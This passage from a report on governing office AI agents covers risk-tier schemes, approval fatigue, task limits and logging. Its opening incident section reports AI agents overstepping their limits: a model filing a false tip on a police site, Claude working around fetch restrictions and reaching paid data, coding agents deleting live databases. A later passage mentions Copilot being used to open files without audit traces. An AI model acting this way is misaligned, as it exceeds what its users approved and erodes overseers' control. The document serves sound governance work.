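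AISI approved the settings deliberately. A specialist team had chosen each one, and each is reasonable in some tests. Removing a model's safeguards helps testers find out what it can do, and many exercises need the internet. The danger came from removing the safeguards and allowing internet access at the same time, with a model that is good at breaking into computers. AISI has changed what the agent can reach and no longer enables internet access as standard.

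The case most like the office agent came from Anthropic's own use of its models, because nobody had listed the tasks. In July 2026 the company had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model used the site's tip form to say it might have information about a case, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, almost 12 weeks later.

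Fortune's report doesn't mention a tier here either, or who at Anthropic approved the work. Read literally, the approval covered the false tip, since the tip was an example task on a randomly selected page. No sensible reviewer would have agreed to it, but the description a reviewer would have had to rely on didn't exclude it. A form for the office agent that reads "helps staff with office work" has the same weakness.

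Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the unintended actions it found into four kinds: running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Most of the cases involved "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

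Persistence matters for tiering because a reviewer could approve a harmless task without knowing which actions the agent will take to finish it. Anthropic is changing its training to make such persistence less likely. It has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

These cases can't show how often agents exceed their approval, because they became public for being unusual. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, but it doesn't give the number of agents that ran without trouble. Cyera sells a product for guarding agents.

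The incidents also differ from the office example because the agents at Replit and PocketOS did things their users never wanted. A recruiter who asks the office agent for the best 20 applicants gets what she asked for, and the other 580 never learn why they heard nothing, so nobody would record an incident. We can therefore learn little from failures in the news about employees who choose high-risk tasks, which may be the more common problem.

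### How many organizations know which agents they have

Only organizations that keep a list of their agents could be tiering them. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, published several surveys between February and April on how many keep such a list.

| Finding | Share of organizations | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a real-time registry or inventory of their agents | 21% | February |
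| Can reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in every environment | 28% | February |
| Can't clearly tell agents' activity from people's | 68% | March |
| Have had agents exceed their intended permissions | 53% | April |
| Have unknown agents running on their systems | 82% | April |
| Had an incident involving an agent in the past year | 65% | April |

The February figures come from CIO Influence, a trade publication, and the March figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). The 53% figure comes from the Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026).

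There seems to be no published figure for the share of organizations that give their agents a risk tier. If 82% of organizations have agents they don't know about, roughly 18% at most could have tiered all of theirs. This is close to the 21% that keep a real-time registry, although different people answered the two surveys. A registry doesn't have to include a tier, so the true share is probably lower.

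These figures deserve some suspicion. Companies that sell security for AI agents commissioned at least three of the surveys. Strata Identity paid for the one in February, and Zenity paid for the one on exceeded permissions, which it says sampled 445 IT and security professionals. According to The Paypers, Token Security paid for the survey with the 82% figure, which 418 IT and security professionals answered online in January. Security staff see more of the failures than other employees, and people with a problem are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

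It is also unclear how the 82% could know that they have unknown agents. Most were probably thinking of agents they had found by surprise, which the organization now knows about and may have rated. "Incident" is similarly vague. Of the organizations that had one, 61% reported exposed data and 35% financial losses, or about 40% and 23% of all respondents. The Cloud Security Alliance's announcement is easy to misread because it puts the 61% directly after the figure for all organizations.

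Even if the true numbers are half as bad, they are a problem for anyone who assigns tiers. The Cloud Security Alliance also found that many agents remain in place, with their permissions and credentials, after people stop needing them. It calls this "retirement debt". Such an agent is still registered under a purpose no one remembers and still has the access it had when its project ended.

Ownership of agents' access is also unclear. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports on another of the association's surveys, of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Agents automated tasks at 67% of their organizations, and responsibility for how agents log in and what they can open was split among several groups. Without an owner for an agent's access, nobody is in a position to notice when that access no longer fits the tier.

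### Whether ordinary access control is enough

Some security specialists would answer that companies solved this problem long ago for employees, who are general-purpose too. Nobody lists all of an employee's tasks when she joins, and she takes on new ones every month. The company gives her an account that opens only some files and holds her responsible for how she uses it, without putting her in a risk tier. On this view, an agent needs the same treatment, and a separate system of AI tiers only adds paperwork.

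Amazon has publicly made a version of this argument. In December 2025, its cloud business, AWS, had an outage in a service that shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes on its own. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes that report, puts the outage at 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was misconfigured permissions on a role, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It added that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had inquired about it.

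According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon said that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". So an approval step existed, but whoever configured the engineer's role had made it too broad. The Decoder reports that AWS afterwards required a colleague to review such changes. Because this review checks what the tool does rather than what it can access, it suggests that Amazon didn't think narrower permissions were quite enough.

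The argument from access control is strong for damage to computer systems. The databases at Replit and PocketOS would have survived if the agents had been unable to reach them. Access control can also deal with some dangerous combinations of permissions. Many companies don't let one clerk both enter a new supplier and pay it, and they could apply the same rule to an agent that reads personnel files and sends mail.

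An agent is less like an employee when it comes to responsibility. A recruiter who ranks applicants by hand knows she is doing it and can explain her choices to a lawyer a year later. If an agent works through her account, the records may show only her name. Because 68% of organizations cannot tell agents' activity from people's, many could not establish afterwards whether a person or an agent had rejected an applicant.

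Access control also does little when the access is legitimate. Anyone may fill in the form on the Philadelphia police site, because the police want tips from strangers. With permissions alone, Anthropic could have prevented the false tip only by keeping the model off the live web, as it now does in its internal evaluations. The recruiter's case is harder still, because she has to open the applications to do her job. The agent that works through her account can therefore open them too, and an ordinary file permission can't let it summarize them but stop it from ranking them.

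## Tiering agents by what they are allowed to do

A company can't list in advance every task employees will give a general-purpose agent, but it can list what the agent can open, change, send and spend. Several proposals start from that list. Others add a check on each action or task, or on how employees use the agent. The decision-maker also varies, and is often someone who has never sat on an AI governance committee.

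### Rating an agent by its permissions and independence

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates two things a reviewer needs to know about an agent. Its action-space is the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, and its autonomy is how freely it chooses its own steps. A coding agent that can list files but has to ask before it reads one is low on both, while one that browses the web, writes code and releases it without asking is high on both.

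In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an agent's abilities inform but don't determine how much autonomy a company allows it. So when the provider of the office agent replaces its model with a better one, the company can keep the old limits.

IMDA lists factors that make an agent's mistakes worse, such as access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to undo. It also lists factors that make mistakes more likely, such as complex tasks and exposure to content from outsiders. It sets no scores or tiers. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, turned similar factors into five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle go through the company's AI impact assessment, and those at the top go on to its technical architects. MSD won't allow the higher levels until it has software that enforces its rules while an agent runs.

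Under this approach, a reviewer or committee still sets the tier but has better evidence. An IT administrator can check the settings to see whether an agent may send mail, but no setting shows whether its purpose is really "productivity".

The Singaporean guidance is likely to change. A minister of state told parliament in October that the government was reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). A company that relies on the guidance should record that it used version 1.5.

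### How ARC turns twelve scores into a tier

A complete scoring method of this kind comes from Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. They work at the Responsible AI Institute and designed ARC for agents that organizations build themselves. An assessor using ARC:

1. records the agent's type, name, industry and region;
2. ticks which of six properties it has, such as pursuing a goal or adapting to feedback, to see whether it is really an agent;
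3. picks one of five autonomy levels, from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch;
4. scores it from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions;
5. ticks further risk factors, such as personal data, financial transactions or credit decisions.

In practice, ARC sets an agent's tier by its highest answer, using only the autonomy level and the twelve scores. An agent is high risk if any dimension scores 3 or if its autonomy level is L5. Otherwise, it is medium risk if its highest score is 2 and low risk if every score is 1. The average score has no effect on the tier, although Liu and colleagues write that it separates medium from low. Among agents that aren't high risk, any with a score of 2 is already medium, and any without one averages exactly 1.

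Low-risk agents get documentation, basic human oversight and logs. Medium-risk agents also get limits on their behavior, closer monitoring and a kill switch. High-risk agents can require outside validation, reports to regulators and board approval. A system of several agents takes the tier of its riskiest member. The company should rescore an agent when its abilities, tools or setting change.

Suppose the company removes the hypothetical office agent's access to personnel files and lets it draft emails but not send them, so an employee has to send each one. The scores below reflect one reasonable reading of ARC's criteria.

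| Dimension | Scores 1 | Scores 3 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight | 2 | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole enterprise | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 2 | 1 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Carries out transactions | 2 | 2 |
| System reach | One internal system | Other domains or outside systems | 2 | 2 |
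| Blast radius | One user | The whole enterprise or the public | 3 | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible | 3 | 1 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs many agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or most valuable data | 3 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines nothing | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences | 2 | 2 |
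| Data egress | Constrained outputs | Several tools or outside paths | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | | 26 | 19 |
| Tier | | | High | Medium |

Neither cut is enough alone, because the agent could still send messages that nobody can recall if it lost only the personnel files, and could still read those files if it were only limited to drafting mail. The result also depends on whether the assessor considers customer records regulated data. An assessor who does would score data sensitivity 3 and leave the agent high risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may score differently.

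They tested ARC only on typical examples of seven kinds of agent, and they call the scores illustrative.

| Type of agent | Autonomy level | Total (12 to 36) | Highest score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | L5 | 28 | 3 | High |
| Tool-using agent | L3 | 25 | 3 | High |
| Physical agent, such as a robot | L5 | 23 | 3 | High |
| Decision support | L1–L2 | 17 | 3 | High |
| Payments and purchasing | L3 | 15 | 2 | Medium |
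| Knowledge assistant | L1–L2 | 14 | 2 | Medium |
| Coding assistant that only suggests code | L1 | 14 | 2 | Medium |

None of the seven agents is low risk. Hardly any useful agent could be low risk, because an agent scores 2 on persistence just for remembering earlier parts of a conversation. A company with 100 agents would therefore have only two tiers in practice.

The payments agent's score also looks wrong. Liu and colleagues describe agents that execute purchases and payments, yet score their action authority as 1, which is reserved for agents that only read or advise. By their own criteria, authority to carry out transactions scores 3 and makes the agent high risk. A busy analyst could also misapply ARC if its designers did so in a worked example. Nobody has yet published a comparison of ARC's tiers with real incidents, or of two assessors' scores for the same agent.

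Liu and colleagues expect critics to find the rule too strict, and reply that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. But a company that adopts ARC should probably raise some of the thresholds for a 2, or its low tier will be empty.

### Why read access is enough to rank people

The agent's tier fell from high to medium, but employees assign tasks, and the same cuts affect the five example tasks quite differently.

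| Task | Tier before | Tier after | Effect of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write up a meeting and send the notes | Low | Low | The employee sends them herself |
| Find a free hour and invite eight people | Low | Low | The employee sends the invitation herself |
| Answer customers who ask about orders | Medium | Low, if someone reads each draft | No answer reaches a customer until an employee sends it |
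| Pick the best 20 of 600 job applications | High | High | The agent can't open personnel files, but it can read applications in the recruiter's inbox |
| Suggest which temporary staff to keep | High | High | The agent can't look up sick days, but the manager can paste them in |

An agent that ranks job applicants needs only permission to read. Limiting it to drafting emails makes no difference, because the ranking appears on the recruiter's screen. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) sorts agents into five levels by what they may do, and puts retrieving, summarizing and classifying in the lowest because they change nothing in any system. Ranking changes nothing in any system either, but a recruiter who stops reading at number 20 does not see the applicants ranked lower.

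ARC has the same weakness. Credit decisions are on its list of further risk factors, which affect the recommended controls but not the tier. Hiring isn't on the list. Two agents with identical permissions get the same tier even if one sorts invoices and the other decides who gets a loan.

One option is to limit what the office agent can read, for example by sending job applications to a mailbox it can't open. IMDA goes further and advises against a single agent with unrestricted access. It suggests several agents with narrow roles, such as one for IT help and another for personnel questions. The personnel agent could then have its own owner and a high tier, while the office agent stays medium. This works well in ordinary use, but a determined recruiter can still paste applications into the office agent.

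The other reply is that permission tiers are meant to limit the damage an agent can do when it makes a mistake or an outsider manipulates it, not to judge the purpose it is used for. Coding agents have deleted live databases, so such limits are worth having. A company that uses them still needs a rule for deciding which tasks are high risk.

### Stanford lets deployers classify their own agents

Under Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)*, whoever deploys an agent also classifies it. The deployer fills in a checklist and rates the agent low, moderate or high risk, considering its data, tool access, influence on decisions, exposure and autonomy, then picks a category for it. An individual agent works for one person through that person's account, an internal workflow agent works for a department, and an external-facing agent deals with outsiders on Stanford's behalf.

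If the rating is low or moderate, she certifies her answers and can start at once. High-risk agents and outside tools that Stanford hasn't approved also need a Data Risk Assessment from the university's privacy and information security offices. The framework covers all administrative data, such as staff and admissions records, but covers other data only if they are high-risk or concern health.

Stanford presents the category as one of the inputs that determine the route, but the category never changes the route. A moderate-risk agent needs only its owner's sign-off to go live, whether it talks to the public or sorts a single employee's mail. The category does change the controls. An external-facing agent needs, among other things, a written analysis of how attackers might abuse it and regular bias checks.

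Stanford chose self-certification to avoid a bottleneck, and deployers who certify inaccurately can face discipline. The threat of discipline deters lying better than it prevents honest mistakes. Stanford would classify the office agent as an individual agent. A recruiter who began using it to rank applicants would have to classify it again, because a change of use case is one of eight changes that require a new rating. But she would probably be the only person who knew that the use had changed.

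### Asking a person to approve each action

A company can also rate each kind of action instead of the whole agent. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, scored each type of internal IT request that its agent handles on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
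| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act alone; a reviewer regularly audits a sample |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

This account is Dayos's own and is one of several company cases that IMDA published. Dayos automates access requests but bars its agent from changing permissions. Granting access usually changes a permission, so the account leaves the boundary between the two unclear.

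Whoever designs the agent decides which actions need approval, and a user or an engineer then gives it. An approval can last a long time. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. A programmer in a hurry can therefore approve a command for months with one click.

People stop reading approval requests when there are many of them. Suppose each of the office agent's 10,000 weekly tasks includes three actions that need approval. The 500 employees would then get 30,000 requests a week, or 12 each per day. Giving every request a minute of attention would take 500 hours a week, the work of about 12 full-time employees, so most employees would click "approve" without reading.

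Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. The blog Hyrax reports that when Anthropic tested people with dangerous commands, they stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), and that the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. If 30 of the office agent's 30,000 weekly requests were dangerous and employees did as well as the people Anthropic tested, they would stop four. Commands in a coding tool aren't office tasks, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check, which stopped 89% of the same commands. People still stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which is a good reason to ask rarely.

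*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of coding agents harming users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched approvals off, and in 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do.

There are several ways to make approval work better:

- **Ask less often.** If only the 2% of actions that are hard to undo need approval, the office agent makes 600 requests a week, and a minute for each takes 10 hours.
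- **Ask about the plan.** Some tools ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, Hyrax reports, so they apparently read them.
- **Show the combined effect.** *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing what an action achieves together with earlier ones. A request to send an email should mention that the agent has just copied salaries into it.
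- **Audit the approvers.** IMDA suggests tracking how often people refuse and how quickly they answer. The company can also occasionally insert a request that any careful reader would refuse.

Letting users write their own rules in advance seems to weaken protection against agent overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote such rules with people who approved actions one at a time. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result favors having an administrator set the rules.

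Better approval requests don't help with the recruiter, because an approval step catches an agent doing something its user didn't want, and she wants the ranking. X0PA, a recruitment software company, sensibly requires human approval at the shortlist and at the final choice, but a recruiter who approves a shortlist sees only the people on it. For high-risk tasks, someone other than the person who made the request should give approval, and should see some of the rejected applications.

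### Approving some tasks and blocking the rest

Task limits tie an agent's permissions to its purpose. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director, who is accountable for the work, decides which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer, and issues a digital credential that specifies them. Secure hardware blocks and logs anything outside those limits.

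This works because payroll is the same job every month. Nobody could write such a credential for an agent that "helps staff with office work", so a company with an office agent would more likely block a few tasks and allow the rest. Microsoft built such limits into Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends mail and schedules meetings for office workers. Cowork refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics. It would probably refuse to suggest whose contracts to renew. But job applicants aren't employees yet, so these limits may not stop a recruiter from having it list applications by years of relevant experience.

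IMDA prefers fixed limits, such as removing a tool, to instructions that a model may fail to follow or a user may get around. Blocking a task is a weaker barrier than withholding a permission, but it can stop an agent that is allowed to read job applications from ranking the applicants. A company with a sensitive hiring process should both block tasks and limit permissions.

If the company blocks too much, employees may turn to personal chatbots, which it cannot monitor. It should therefore offer an approved way to do a blocked task, such as using the specialist ranker once the committee has reviewed it.

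### Approving a platform and reviewing additions

A company that runs hundreds of agents on one platform can review the platform thoroughly once and then review only what people add. GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, introduced coding agents this way in October 2025. It began with its own employees, on less critical systems, and blocked connections to outside tools. It is now extending the agents to developers in other agencies and allowing outside tools from an approved list, starting with the design program Figma. A central team approves the platform and each new connection, and the developers choose the tasks.

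MSD applies a similar rule to agents inside software it buys. By default, these agents can act only within the vendor's product, so an agent in the recruitment software couldn't search the company's mail.

Microsoft rebuilt its internal Responsible AI Standard in layers like these, with core requirements for every model, platform and application and extra requirements for particular scenarios, such as agents. The Standard now has its first chapter on deploying other companies' AI applications. Teams first check whether a use is Restricted, which means it can't proceed, or Sensitive, which sends it to specialist review. They record the intended use and known limits in an internal registry, and write down the remaining risk and the reason for going ahead. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that governing agents increasingly depends on agent identities, tool permissions and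 monitoring of actions.

Cowork went to Sensitive Uses review because it is an agent, although nobody had proposed a sensitive task for it. It works with the permissions its user already has, and it needs approval to send or change content unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. An instruction like "answer all these customers" could therefore count as permission for every answer.

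Platform approval is weakest when someone makes a small addition to an agent, such as a payroll connection, so the reviewer should rate the whole agent as it will be after the change. IMDA suggests a light check for a reworded instruction, a full review for a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for a change that affects high-stakes decisions. In October it also released a kit for testing which tools an agent uses, what data it opens and what it decides (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). Running the same tests before and after each addition would show what had changed.

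### Watching use and changing the tier

None of these methods shows what employees actually ask for. To find that out, a company has to look at the tasks themselves, and some designs do so as each task runs. In *Beyond Autonomy* (2026), a controlling program scores each task on signals that include the type of operation, the number of records involved and whether the task crosses departments, and assigns it one of three tiers. The tier rises if the agent picks a tool that can change data or if the task expands to more records. The agent doing the work can't lower its own tier. The record count is a useful clue to purpose, because someone who opens 600 applications at once is probably sorting them.

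Filtering finds high-risk tasks much faster than reading tasks at random. Suppose a filter flags 90% of the office agent's 50 high-risk tasks and, by mistake, 2% of the other 9,950. An analyst would get 244 flagged tasks a week, 45 of them high risk. Checking them at two minutes each would take about eight hours. Random reading would take more than twice as long to find about three high-risk tasks. A real filter might do worse, but only a very bad one would find fewer high-risk tasks per hour than random reading.

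Monitoring means reading what employees write, which may include a request to draft a complaint about a manager or a message about an illness. The company can reduce the intrusion by telling staff in advance what it records, logging actions and record counts instead of full text, and letting only a few people outside the employee's chain of command open flagged tasks. It can study general patterns without identifying anyone, as Microsoft did when it analyzed 37.5 million Copilot conversations in aggregated form to learn how people used Copilot. But a flagged ranking concerns a particular recruiter, so the company will sometimes have to look at individuals. It should agree on the rules with staff before monitoring starts.

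Monitoring also finds harm late. By the time the analyst opens the flagged ranking, the recruiter may have rejected 580 people. The company can also check actions before they take effect. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a framework, published by the Monetary Authority of Singapore with banks and technology firms, in which checkpoints verify and record an agent's proposed financial action before it happens. Such checkpoints suit limits that software can check, such as a maximum payment, better than questions of fairness. For hiring, a simpler measure is to hold rejection letters for a week, so that the analyst has time to reopen the applications.

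Logs can also have gaps. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log that customers rely on. Microsoft searched more than 90 million other records, found no evidence of harm and fixed the fault. A company that tiers agents by observed use should periodically test whether its logs capture what those agents do.

### Who grants access and what the record should show

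The committee approved the applicant ranker before anyone could use it. For an office agent, it approves a platform, and other people then change the platform's risk. When an administrator connects the payroll system, a director issues a credential, or an employee clicks "always allow", that person makes a tiering decision, often without knowing it.

The committee can keep control by deciding in advance who may grant each permission. It might let IT approve access to calendars and public web pages on its own, and require a risk reviewer's signature for any change that would let an agent both read data about people and send messages outside the company. It might reserve for itself the decision to let an agent change payroll. The owner of the data should usually agree too, but for personnel data that may be the head of personnel, who may also be the person who wants the ranking, so the reviewer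 should come from another department.

IMDA adds a rule of thumb that nobody should give an agent more access than they have themselves. It is a good minimum, though it wouldn't stop the recruiter.

IMDA and Stanford differ on whose name the logs should show. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to an accountable person or department, and that the logs show when it acted on someone's behalf. Stanford requires this for department and public-facing agents but lets individual agents use their user's identity. For decisions about people, IMDA's approach is better because it separates the recruiter's choices from the agent's.

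Every grant of access should leave a short record, which the administrator can complete in a few minutes.

| Entry | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|
| Agent, model version and owner | Office agent, spring version, head of operations |
| Permission and its limits | Read customer records; no export |
| Who asked, who granted it, who reviewed it | Sales manager, IT administrator, privacy analyst |
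| Tasks it is for | Answering questions about orders |
| Tasks it is not for | Ranking or assessing people |
| Tier of the whole agent before and after | Medium, medium |
| Reason for accepting the remaining risk | An employee sends every message herself |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if anyone adds a tool |

Companies are most likely to leave out the entry that lists the tasks the permission is not meant for. Without it, an auditor who found the recruiter's ranking in the logs would see only that the agent had stayed within its permissions.
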